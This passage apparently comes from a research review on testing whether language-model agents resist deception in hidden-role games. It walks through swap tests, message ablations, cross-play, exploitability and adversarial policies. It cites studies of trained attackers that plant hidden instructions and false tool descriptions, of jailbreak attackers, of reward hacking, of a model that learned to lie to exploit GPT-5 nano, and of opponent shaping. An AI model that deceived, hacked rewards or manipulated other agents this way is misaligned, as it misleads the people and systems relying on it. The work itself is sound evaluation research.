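Later experiments on multiple-choice questions made the styles more alike. In the adversarial version, a single model wrote the arguments for every answer, right or wrong, and was told to sound confident and persuasive. Qwen 3-4B, trained to judge only the current arguments, scored 62.5% in this version on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It scored 82.5% in the natural version, where four different models tried to answer correctly. Qwen 3-8B scored 50.0% in the adversarial version and 77.5% in the natural one. This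 suggests that the models had relied partly on differences in style or general quality. But the two versions differed in more than style. For example, the weaker peers in the natural version could sometimes be right, whereas three of the four peers in the adversarial version were always wrong.

### Teaching a model to use a track record

To make models use the history, Zhou and colleagues split the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it sees these profiles, the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the history. Because the model doesn't see the current answers in the first stage, it can't use them to decide who is reliable.

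They also tried adding a reward of 1 for naming the reliable peer at the end of the first stage. The table gives Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy after training with each design.

| Task | One stage | Two stages | Two stages with naming reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, answers only | 73.0% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Math500, reasoning | 86.5% | 94.6% | 100% |
| LiveCode, answers only | 75.7% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
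| LiveCode, reasoning | 86.5% | 91.9% | 100% |

One peer was right on every question, so a model with 3 billion parameters could score 100% by identifying and copying that peer, without mastering mathematics and programming.

Adding the same naming reward to the one-stage design lowered accuracy in all four settings. The largest drop was on LiveCode with answers only, from 75.7% to 55.4%. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking and say that the model learned to name a peer from cues in the current answers instead of the history. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the drop, since a model that correctly identified the reliable peer this way could have copied its answer. The swap test would also help check their explanation. If they are right, a swap should make the model name the peer that answers the current question correctly, despite that peer's bad record.

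### Trust that a deceiver can earn

After the remedy, the swap test gave very different results. These figures are for MMLU-Pro, a set of general-knowledge questions, with one reliable peer and three unreliable ones. The models saw the peers' reasoning and had to name the most trustworthy peer. Only the two Qwen models had training for this, and the others followed the two-stage instructions.

| Model | Alone | With peers | Reliability swapped |
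|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

Zhou and colleagues welcome the large drops as proof that the models now use reputation. They are right, but the drops also show how much damage a trusted peer can do. Every model except GPT-5-mini did worse after the swap than alone. The worst case was Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA when it saw only the peers' answers. It scored 90.0% alone, 97.5% with a reliable peer, and 35.0% after the swap.

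Trusting a peer is worthwhile only if the peer misleads the agent rarely enough. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini gained 13.3 points over working alone when its trusted peer was right and lost 20.0 when the peer was wrong. Trust therefore helped on average as long as the peer misled Gemini on fewer than $13.3/(13.3+20.0)=40\%$ of questions. On GPQA, Gemini gained 7.5 points and lost 55, so the limit was 12%. A deceiver can do much more harm than these averages suggest, because it can save its lies for the decisions that matter most.

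The remedy could also lower accuracy on the all-wrong test. With answers only on GPQA, Gemini got 72.5% right without any history and 35.0% with the two-stage method. When the researchers also gave it a solution it had worked out before seeing the peers, its accuracy recovered to 55.0%. The same addition raised DeepSeek from 45.0% to 65.0% and GPT-5-mini from 72.5% to 80.0%. The GPQA test set has only 40 questions, but the gains make sense, because a listener with its own solution can compare a trusted peer's claim with it.

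A deceiver may be able to win a model's trust by agreeing with it, without a record of being right. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) simulated quiz contests and varied how often the peers had agreed with the model on earlier questions. When peers gave a plausible wrong answer to a question the untrained Qwen-14B had originally got right, the model kept its answer 67.5% of the time if they had never agreed with it before, and 54.0% if they always had. They varied agreement in five steps from 0% to 100%, so they could also check whether resistance fell as agreement rose across the range, which comparing only two levels can't show.

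Their results include a useful warning about interpreting drops. Suppose a model is right on a share $p$ of questions before it hears from its peers, keeps a share $R$ of those right answers and corrects a share $U$ of its wrong ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

$$pR+(1-p)U.$$

If two models each keep 80% of their right answers after hearing from peers ($R=0.8$) and correct 30% of their wrong ones ($U=0.3$), one that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 55%, while one that starts at 70% falls to 65%. Both respond to their peers in the same way, but the better model has more right answers to lose. Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy but often widened the drop under social influence, which they describe as a loss of robustness. Some of that widening may come from the higher starting accuracy. When peers gave plausible wrong answers, training slightly raised both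 Qwen-14B's $R$, from 54.0% to 57.7%, and its $U$, from 13.9% to 16.7%. It is therefore better to report $R$ and $U$ separately than to report only the drop.

### Sending information and using it

In a co-trained group, researchers also need to know whether the listener uses the messages at all. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two requirements for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it has observed or what it does. It shows positive listening if another agent's messages change its behaviour. Writing $\pi(o,m)$ for the behaviour of a listener that observes $o$ and receives message $m$, positive listening requires some message for which

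$$\lVert\pi(o,\mathbf{0})-\pi(o,m)\rVert>0,$$

where $\mathbf{0}$ is a blank message and the double bars measure the difference between the two behaviours.

Agents can send informative messages even when their partners don't use them. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games. Both agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose their actions at the same time. The payoffs changed at random every round, so knowing the other agent's next action would have been useful. The researchers measured how much information each agent's message contained about its own next action. In games with two possible actions, the score was about 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans.

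The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The senders' original messages still predicted their actions just as well, with a score of 0.20, although no agent could have used them. The average reward also stayed about the same, at 1.42 compared with 1.43. The messages were informative by accident, because a single network produced both the message and the action from the same internal features. The two were therefore correlated even when the part that produced messages had no training. With separate networks, the score fell to 0.03.

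To measure listening directly, one can hold the situation fixed and change only the message. If the sender chooses message $m$ with probability $p(m)$ and the listener then takes action $a$ with probability $p(a\mid m)$, the causal influence of the message is

$$\sum_{m}p(m)\sum_{a}p(a\mid m)\ln\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose Red is equally likely to accuse Blue or Purple, and these are the only two players Yellow might vote for. If Yellow votes for Blue 70% of the time when Red accuses Blue and 30% of the time when Red accuses Purple, the influence is about 0.08. If Yellow votes for Blue equally often in both cases, the influence is zero. Lowe and colleagues found almost no influence in 89.3% of games with two actions per agent and in 99.9% of games with eight.

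A team might therefore see crewmates' messages become more informative during training and wrongly conclude that the crew has learned to listen. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that agents easily converge on non-verbal or degenerate strategies even when they appear to be communicating. The Among Us crews that voted out whoever spoke behaved in much the same way.

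Positive listening does not show resistance to deception either, because a crewmate that believed every lie would easily meet that standard. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it "a relatively weak demand". Resistance also depends on whether messages move the listener towards the truth or away from it, which the belief surveys can measure.

### Removing and replacing messages

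Removing discussion is the obvious way to test whether a crew depends on it. If the crew's votes become less accurate, it was probably learning something useful from what others said. A stable score is harder to interpret if its votes were no better than chance to begin with. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) tested ten language models and found that the smallest were not reliably better than chance at voting for hidden opponents in most hidden-role games. Such a model might believe lies and honest reports equally often, and score about the same without hearing either.

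A drop in accuracy can mislead too. Players who can't talk may also lose the chance to reason in writing, which could help them even if nobody else reads it. Lowe and colleagues point out that trained agents may fail when their input differs greatly from their training data, so blank messages could lower a listener's score even if the real ones contained nothing useful.

It is therefore better to let everyone speak and replace what the listener receives. For example, the team could replace Red's message with one that an imposter sent at the same stage of another game, changing the names to fit. The replacement looks normal but has nothing to do with the current game. If the team replaces everybody's messages like this and the listener's accuracy stays the same, the listener wasn't using their content. To find out how much communication contributes overall, Lowe and colleagues recommend training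 from the start one set of agents with communication and another without it.

Some agents have a setting that makes this test possible. The agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) combines probabilities calculated from events in a hidden-role game with a language model's assessment of who is suspicious. Setting one number to zero removes the language model's contribution. Over 40 games, the complete agent did better than versions with only one of the two sources, so language added information that the events did not provide.

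Replaying a single decision can show which evidence affected it. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) analyses 289 Among Us votes by crewmates against fellow crewmates. In each replay, the researchers kept the public statements and removed some of the voter's private context, which could include observations, earlier reasoning and a summary of its memories. A team testing deception resistance could instead keep what Yellow saw and remove what Red said.

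The procedure has three good safeguards. The researchers sampled ten votes for each version, because a language model may vote differently even when nothing has changed. If $x$ of the ten went to the original target, they estimated the probability as $(x+0.5)/11$, which avoids estimates of exactly 0 or 1. If eight of ten votes go against Blue with Red's message and two without it, removing the message lowers the estimate from 0.77 to 0.23. After selecting a piece of context to remove, they tested it on fresh samples, because the largest effect in one set of samples may be partly due to chance. They also replayed 266 correct votes to check whether the same treatment ruined good decisions.

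### Taking away the deception

The team can test crews from early and late in training, with and without lies, to separate resistance to deception from everything else the crews have learned. The imposter should still move and kill crewmates as before, but in half the games the team replaces its misleading messages with neutral ones. The figures below are invented.

| | With lies | Without lies |
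|---|---|---|
| Early crew's win rate | 50% | 62% |
| Late crew's win rate | 65% | 67% |
| Improvement | 15 points | 5 points |

Five points of the improvement appear even without lies, so they probably come from other skills. The other ten come from losing fewer games to lies. If the late crew had improved by 15 points in both columns, the rise in reward would not be evidence of greater resistance to lies.

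A crew that ignored everyone would also lose fewer games to lies. The team can check for this by replacing the honest crewmates' messages as well. A crew that can tell honest messages from lies should then do worse because it has lost real evidence, while the results of a crew that ignores everyone should barely change.

### Names, speaking order and wording

Some changes should not affect a listener that judges evidence. If the team swaps the names Red and Purple throughout a game, Yellow should vote for the same player under the new name. A drop in accuracy would suggest that Yellow had learned to associate a name with guilt, perhaps because the environment assigned the imposter role to that name too often.

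Another test is to move a statement from one player to another, though the prediction is less simple. If Yellow has no evidence about Red or Purple, it should treat an accusation the same way whichever of them makes it. But seeing Red next to a body would give Yellow good reason to treat Red's accusation differently, so the team must choose cases in which Yellow has no such evidence.

Speaking order needs the same care. It affected accuracy in the teams of language models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested, and a listener that believes whichever report comes last is easy to exploit. Two independent reports about where people were can come in either order, but reversing an accusation and its reply produces nonsense.

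Rewording a lie tests whether the listener responds to its content. *Beyond Survival* (2025) is a good model for this test. It presents situations from Werewolf in two versions with the same correct answer, one with the players' original speech and one with short, neutral summaries. The summaries keep every claim, its speaker and all public actions, but leave out commands and similar phrasing. People then check that the summaries are accurate and neutral.

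If a trained listener catches 80% of lies in the original speech but only 55% after neutral rewriting, it probably learned to recognise the imposter's way of talking. This skill would be fragile, because the imposter could learn to talk differently. The team should rewrite the honest messages in the same way, or the listener could tell them from the lies by style alone. The team should also test persuasive rewrites, since a listener that catches neutrally worded lies may still believe persuasive ones.

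### Setting a shaping reward to zero

If training used shaping rewards, the team can recalculate the average reward with each one set to zero. Suppose a crew's average rises from 0.30 to 0.60, and a bonus for chores accounts for 0.10 of the first figure and 0.35 of the second. Without the bonus, the average rises only from 0.20 to 0.25, so five sixths of the improvement came from chores.

This recalculation changes the score but not the crew's behaviour. A frozen policy acts on what it observes, which usually doesn't include its reward, so removing the bonus at test time can't make it stop doing chores or making accusations. To find out what behaviour a shaping reward produced, the team has to train another crew from the same starting point without it. When Sarkar and colleagues left out their speaking reward, crewmates still wrote coherent messages and often shared their suspicions. The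 reward was therefore not the only cause of the discussion, though adding it raised the win rate.

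## Testing against opponents the agent did not train with

The lies in these tests usually come from the imposter in the listener's own training run, so a listener can do well in all of them by adapting to that one deceiver. To find out how far its resistance extends, the team has to test it against other imposters, starting with those from other stages of the same run, then those from other runs, and finally one trained solely to beat this listener.

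### Early and late versions of both sides

Cross-play means pairing agents that did not train together. In the simplest version, a team saves copies of the listener and the deceiver early and late in training, then plays all four listener-deceiver pairings. These invented figures are the listener's win rates.

| | Old deceiver | New deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Old listener | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| New listener | 0.55 | 0.65 |

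The training log shows only that the win rate rose from 0.50 to 0.65. If the new listener is swapped in first, the win rate rises to 0.55, and swapping in the new deceiver then raises it to 0.65. The better listener accounts for 0.05 of the rise and the weaker deceiver for 0.10. Swapping in the new deceiver first gives the same split, because the win rate goes from 0.50 to 0.60 and then to 0.65.

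The order makes no difference here because the new listener is 0.05 better than the old one against both deceivers. Usually it does make a difference. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of listener $i$ against deceiver $j$, with 0 for old and 1 for new. The listener's share of the rise is $W_{10}-W_{00}$ if the listener changes first and $W_{11}-W_{01}$ if the deceiver does. The second exceeds the first by

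$$I=W_{11}-W_{10}-W_{01}+W_{00}.$$

For the figures above, $I=0.65-0.55-0.60+0.50=0$. If the old listener had won only 0.50 of its games against the new deceiver, $I$ would be 0.10. The listener would account for 0.05 of the rise under one order and all 0.15 under the other. Both answers are correct, because the new listener would be much better than the old one against the new deceiver but only slightly better against the old deceiver. A team should report all four win rates, because a single split would not show this difference.

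This test also needs many games. With 400 games for each combination, the margin of error is about ±0.07 for the listener's improvement of 0.05 and ±0.10 for $I$. With 1,600 games, the margins fall to about ±0.035 and ±0.05.

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a defender together, both versions of Qwen3-8B. The attacker writes tasks for the defender, an agent that uses software tools, and plants manipulations in them, such as false claims, misleading tool descriptions or hidden instructions. The defender tries to complete the legitimate part of each task without doing anything unsafe. Afterward, attackers from several stages of training each wrote tasks from the same 100 starting scenarios, which had not been used in training, and every defender attempted all the tasks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

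| | First attacker | Final attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original defender | 55.81% | 92.59% |
| Final defender | Below 49.82% | 49.82% |

The upper limit in the bottom left cell follows from Wang and colleagues' finding that later attackers succeeded more often against every defender.

Both the attacker and the defender improved greatly during training, but comparing only the first pair with the final pair would hide most of this progress, because attack success fell by just six points. Against the original defender, the final attacker's success rate was 37 points higher than the first attacker's. The final defender cut the final attacker's success rate by 43 points. On a separate benchmark, the final defender completed 66.5% of legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 53.6% for the original, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse.

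### A deceiver that gets worse

The opposite can also happen. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to disguise harmful requests and models that learn to refuse them. This subject differs from deception in games, but their test for attackers applies directly. They took attackers trained with their own method, DACE, and with an earlier one, MAGIC, and tested each on the defender it had trained with and on four models that had taken no part in training.

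| Attacker | Success against the method's own defender | Average success against four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5% (MAGIC), 10.3% (DACE) | 33.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 7.7% | 43.9% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 3.8% | 14.3% |
| DACE, step 300 | 5.3% | 67.7% |

By step 300, the two trained attackers had similarly low success rates against their own defenders. Against other models, MAGIC's attacker did worse than an untrained one, while the other trained attacker was very effective. The untrained attacker also beat MAGIC's defender more than twice as often as MAGIC's own attacker did, so the defender was weaker than its results in training suggested.

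An imposter can decline in the same way, so the team should also test the imposter's lies on unchanged listeners built from other models. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test and found that their attacker's skill extended beyond the small model it had trained against. The final attacker succeeded in 80.7% of attempts against Llama3.3-70B, up from 43.7% for the first attacker, and in 22.5% against GPT-5, up from 12.3%.

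Cross-play can also show whether a listener has forgotten how to handle old lies. Yu and colleagues define forgetting between an early time $t_0$ and a later time $t$ as

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal H_{t_0}}\left[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal H_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that succeeded at the early time, and $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ is the probability that attack $x$ succeeds against the defender at time $t$. A positive value means the later defender is more vulnerable to old attacks.

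For a listener, this set has the serious drawback of leaving out the lies that the early listener caught, which are the ones it could have forgotten how to catch. Success is also partly luck, so attacks chosen because they succeeded once will tend to do worse on a second try, even if the listener hasn't changed. A team can avoid both problems by saving a random sample of lies from each stage, whether or not they worked, and running new tests of the early and late listeners on that sample.

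### Opponents and partners from other runs

Imposters from different stages of one run share a history, and may all lie in similar ways. Agents from separate runs are a stricter test. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents several times from different random seeds and then mixed the pairs. If $\bar D$ is the average reward of agents that trained together and $\bar O$ the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

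$$\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

In a laser-tag game, the loss ranged from 34% to 72% on three small maps, even though all the runs used the same algorithm and rules. In a food-gathering game, there was almost no loss. Agents can overfit to one another, just as a classifier can overfit to its training examples, but how much they do depends on the game.

In a hidden-role game, a listener has both partners and opponents, and a drop in its performance means something different depending on which are unfamiliar. A drop with unfamiliar crewmates suggests that the crew relied on a convention, like the Among Us crews that voted out whoever spoke. A drop against an unfamiliar imposter is more surprising, because the familiar imposter had the advantage of training against this listener. It probably means that the listener learned to counter one imposter's habits.

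*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of test into a benchmark. It separates the agents under test, called the focal population, from a background population of frozen agents that the focal agents never meet in training. The focal agents are the majority in some scenarios, where they have to cope with a few background agents, and the minority in others, where they have to fit in with the background agents' behavior. A similar design for Yellow would vary the crewmates and the imposter separately.

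| Crewmates | Imposter | Likely reason for a drop in Yellow's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same run | Another run | Yellow learned to counter one imposter |
| Another run | Same run | Yellow relied on a convention |
| Another run | Another run | Either or both |

The new imposters should also differ from one another. A hundred imposters that all invent alibis test only resistance to invented alibis. Yu and colleagues measured variety by sorting attacks into a grid of 12 subjects and 10 styles. Near the end of training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the 120 cells and MAGIC's used 46%. A grid for deception could sort attempts by method (fabrication, omission or a misleading truth) and by subject, such as the imposter's own movements or another player's.

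Counting the cells in use can exaggerate variety, because a cell counts even if the attacker used it only once. Shannon entropy, which also reflects how evenly the attacks are spread, was 3.46 for DACE and 3.38 for MAGIC. Attacks spread evenly over about 32 and 29 cells, respectively, would give the same values. DACE's attacker tried many more combinations than MAGIC's but concentrated on a few of them almost as heavily. The labels are also not fully comparable, because DACE's attacker declared its own strategy, while the researchers labelled MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

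Training against an attacker that also learns seems to help with unfamiliar attacks. On Agent-SafetyBench, a set of tests written independently of Wang and colleagues' training, attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the original model, 31.0% after training against a fixed attacker, and 22.9% after training against a learning one. The full method, which gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary, reduced the rate to 17.8%.

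Success against a familiar kind of attack is weak evidence of success against an unfamiliar kind. In Yu and colleagues' cross-play, attackers succeeded at most 3.4% of the time against the defender from the same round. All of those attacks used a single message. When another system spread its attacks over several messages, 37.5% of individual attempts succeeded against a DACE defender, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 79.1% of the requests. The latter figure was 94.9% for the untrained model, so the defender had improved but was still far from robust. An imposter that builds up a false story over a whole discussion could similarly fool a listener that has only faced isolated lies.

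### Ratings and the pool behind them

A single rating that summarizes an agent's results against many opponents depends on which opponents are in the pool. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared language models at chess, poker and Werewolf. Its chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. Only the differences matter, so the researchers set the lowest-rated model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0, which gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview a rating of 1,325. If a weaker model joined the pool and became the new zero, every other model's rating would rise without any of them playing better.

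The choice of opponents in a pool can change how agents rank. Grok 4 came third of ten models at poker, winning an average of 27.1 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, yet it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It ranked third because of large wins in favourable pairings, including a 90% win rate against GPT-5 mini.

GPT-5 mini lost an average of 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, and its opponents won what it lost. Each of the other nine models played one ninth of its hands against GPT-5 mini, which raised their overall results by an average of about 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands. Without GPT-5 mini, the nine would have averaged zero. Similarly, one very weak imposter in the pool can raise a listener's average win rate.

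Near-duplicate opponents can also distort scores. Suppose a pool contains three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so each scores 50%. If three more rock players join, paper wins four of its five matches and scores 80%, while scissors drops to 20%, even though no player has changed strategy. Similarly, a listener tested against twenty saved imposters from one run could score well by countering a single trick.

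*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Elo ratings are vulnerable to this redundancy and proposes a rating based on game theory instead. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a version of it for Werewolf. In their evaluation game, two players each choose a model, and a third chooses the role in which to compare them. The third player scores higher when the role separates the two models more. An equilibrium of this game gives a set of informative match-ups, and a model's rating is its average margin in them. This reduces the influence of redundant models and easy roles.

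The rating still depends on the pool of models, because it is calculated from each model's win rate in each role, averaged over all its recorded games, and those win rates depend on who else was playing. No method can account for a strategy that no model in the pool uses. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also list models joining and leaving the pool as an obstacle to comparing ratings over time. A team judging a training run can reduce the problem by keeping a fixed set of imposters as a reference and publishing the result for each one, including the worst.

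### An opponent trained to beat the listener

A rating averages over opponents, but a real-world deceiver may have studied its target. In that case, the relevant measure is how well the listener does against the opponent it handles worst.

Take a zero-sum game, and let $V(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average reward of listener $\pi$ against deceiver $\sigma$. The value of the game, $v^*$, is the highest average reward that a listener can guarantee itself whatever the deceiver does:

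$$v^*=\max_\pi\min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma).$$

The exploitability of a particular listener is how far it falls short of this guarantee when the deceiver plays its best reply:

$$E(\pi)=v^*-\min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the listener can guarantee itself the full value of the game.

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero when a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. If an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent that always plays paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest, averaging 0.25 points per game. Paper is the best reply, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

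Nobody can calculate the best reply in a game like Among Us, and nobody knows the game's value. A team can instead freeze the listener, train a new deceiver $\hat\sigma$ against it, and compare the result with that of the deceiver $\sigma_0$ from the original run:

$$V(\pi,\sigma_0)-V(\pi,\hat\sigma)\;\le\;V(\pi,\sigma_0)-\min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma).$$

The left side is the gain that the new deceiver found, and the right side is the largest possible gain. Training may stop too early or settle on a mediocre strategy, so the gain it finds is only a lower bound. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an attacker that had learned to play paper only 60% of the time, and rock and scissors 20% each, would win an average of 0.10. Whoever trained the attacker might conclude that the agent was much safer than it is.

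A large gain for the attacker shows that the listener is exploitable, but a small gain may only mean that the attacker is weak. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that when they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, its attacks converged on a few patterns, whatever request it started from. Such an attacker can find one weakness and miss others, so it makes sense to train several attackers from different starting points.

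The team should also check that its attacker training works by running it on a listener with a known weakness, such as a crewmate that believes the first accusation. If the attacker can't find that weakness, its failure against the real listener is very little evidence that the listener is robust. Giving the attacker every advantage helps, such as a reward for each shift in the listener's private estimates of who is guilty. If the team trains twenty attackers and picks the best, it should measure that attacker's gain again on new games.

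A test of resistance to deception should let the attacker control only what the imposter says, while the old policy controls its movements and killings. Otherwise the imposter might win by hunting better. The retrained imposters in Among Us could learn to both talk and hunt better, so the crews' results against them measure resistance to a better player in general.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives every prompt a response that their reward model scores as safe. The defender could refuse everything and receive a reward of zero, so its equilibrium reward can't be lower than zero. If some prompt did push the reward below zero, the attacker would gain by using it, so the policies would not be at equilibrium. The researchers acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is difficult to reach in practice.

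By the same reasoning, in a zero-sum game where the deceiver can only send messages, a listener at equilibrium is guaranteed only to do at least as well as it would by ignoring them all. A listener that ignores every message also meets this standard, so low exploitability alone does not prove good judgement. This test therefore needs honest speakers too.

### Strong agents with cheap weaknesses

An agent can beat nearly every ordinary opponent and still lose to one that is weak at the game. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) showed this with simulated robots trained by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers stopped training the runner and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It collapsed on the ground in a way that made the runner fall over, and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for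 an ordinary blocker.

When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time but did worse against ordinary blockers, because it could no longer see where they were. Similarly, a listener could resist lies by ignoring everyone, but it would also miss true information.

In the most famous case, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo detected the danger to the ring too late. KataGo's rating didn't reflect this weakness because it was based on games against opponents that didn't play this way.

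*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Some of them protected KataGo against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Once a listener has learned to catch one attacker, evaluators should therefore train a new attacker and test the listener against it.

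### Agents that learned to retaliate

Recent work has applied this kind of test to language models that negotiate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained agents in social dilemmas, where each agent can gain by being selfish but all do worse if everyone is selfish. The simplest is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and an agent who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

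The game most relevant to deception is the new Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The agents exchange one message each, in which they may lie, and then propose how many coins to take. After each round, the game reveals both hands and both proposals.

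Two agents earn the most combined if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Together they then earn 100 per round, an average of 50 each, because each holds the winning hand half the time. If both claim all ten coins and receive five each, they earn 55 combined.

Ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning made the agents greedy in every environment and model family that Piche and colleagues tested. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with better results than mutual defection and drifted down towards it. In Trust-and-Split, the Qwen models briefly did better before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started with very low rewards and went straight to greedy play. For those two families, the average reward rose during training as the agents learned to take everything. They usually reported their hands honestly but still claimed all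 the coins, so a test of whether their messages were honest would have missed the greedy play.

Rewarding each agent for the total earned by both produced the opposite problem. These agents cooperated perfectly with one another and earned the highest possible reward, but greedy agents easily exploited them. Testing them only with their training partners would not have revealed this weakness.

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how the other agent benefits. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent could normally expect. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, $A_t^1$. The new method replaces this with

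$$A_t^1+\beta\gamma A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1,$$

where $A_t^2$ is the other agent's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The sum records how well the agent has done so far.

Suppose a greedy claim gives the agent an advantage of 1 and costs its partner 1, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If the sum is 2 because the partner has been generous, the expression equals $1-1.8=-0.8$, and training discourages the claim. If the sum is −2 because the partner has been greedy, the expression equals $1+1.8=2.8$, and training encourages the claim. Agents therefore learn to treat others as others have treated them. In half of the training games, they played against earlier versions of themselves, to keep them from getting stuck in mutual greed.

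In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. In a second game, where both agents know the values of the items they divide, they reached about 86% of the full benefit of cooperation. Their strategy there was less forgiving, since one selfish proposal could lead to lasting retaliation. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with one another and with the generous agents, and almost always claimed everything against greedy ones.

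The researchers also froze agents and trained new ones against them. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit a frozen GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps. Its reward kept rising while GPT-5 nano's fell. It sometimes lied about which hand was better and proposed a split to match the lie, and GPT-5 nano went along with it. When the researchers trained new agents against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the new agents learned to cooperate because cooperating earned them more reward.

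The first result is a check on the second because it shows that this kind of training can find an easy weakness when one exists. But it is weak evidence that advanced models are exploitable in general, because it comes from one run against the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. The second result covers only the six of eight Advantage Alignment runs that had reached high joint rewards. It therefore shows what the method achieves when it works, but not how the other two agents would have fared.

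The conclusion that these agents can't be exploited is too strong. Even perfect tit-for-tat can be exploited in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Over ten rounds, an opponent earns 30 points by always cooperating and only 14 by always defecting. If it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, it earns 32 and leaves the tit-for-tat agent with 27. The gain is small here, but in other settings the last round could matter most.

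This experiment also shows why measuring exploitation outside zero-sum games requires recording both what the new opponent gains and what the frozen agent loses. The opponent may gain because it has learned to cooperate, which does the agent no harm.

Advantage Alignment makes lying unprofitable, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that an agent can recognise a lie. In Trust-and-Split, the hands are revealed after every round, so a cheated agent can retaliate in the next. In the voting game, by contrast, Yellow may never find out what Red did, and gets no second chance if the vote ends the game. Testing deception resistance with Trust-and-Split would require keeping the hands hidden, or making the last round unpredictable and counting how often the agent believes a false claim.

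### A listener that keeps learning

Freezing the listener makes the test repeatable, but it excludes opponents that manipulate how the listener learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models to do this in repeated games. One agent, the learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode to increase its reward from that episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, to increase its total reward over all five. The shaper could therefore benefit from giving up some reward early if this taught the learner a habit that the shaper could exploit later.

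When two ordinary learners played the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting. A shaper playing against an ordinary learner could steer it into a pattern that favoured the shaper, and did the same in two other competitive games. The shaper never saw the learner's weights and influenced them only through its moves. In cooperative games, shapers steered learners towards results that were better for both players.

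A deceiver could use the same approach on a crewmate that keeps learning after the tests are over. It could tell the truth for many games until the crewmate learned to believe that kind of report, and then start lying. A test of the frozen crewmate would miss this weakness because it would not exist yet. If the crewmate will keep learning in use, the team should also let it learn during the test, against an opponent whose reward covers the whole test period.

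## Combining the tests into a verdict

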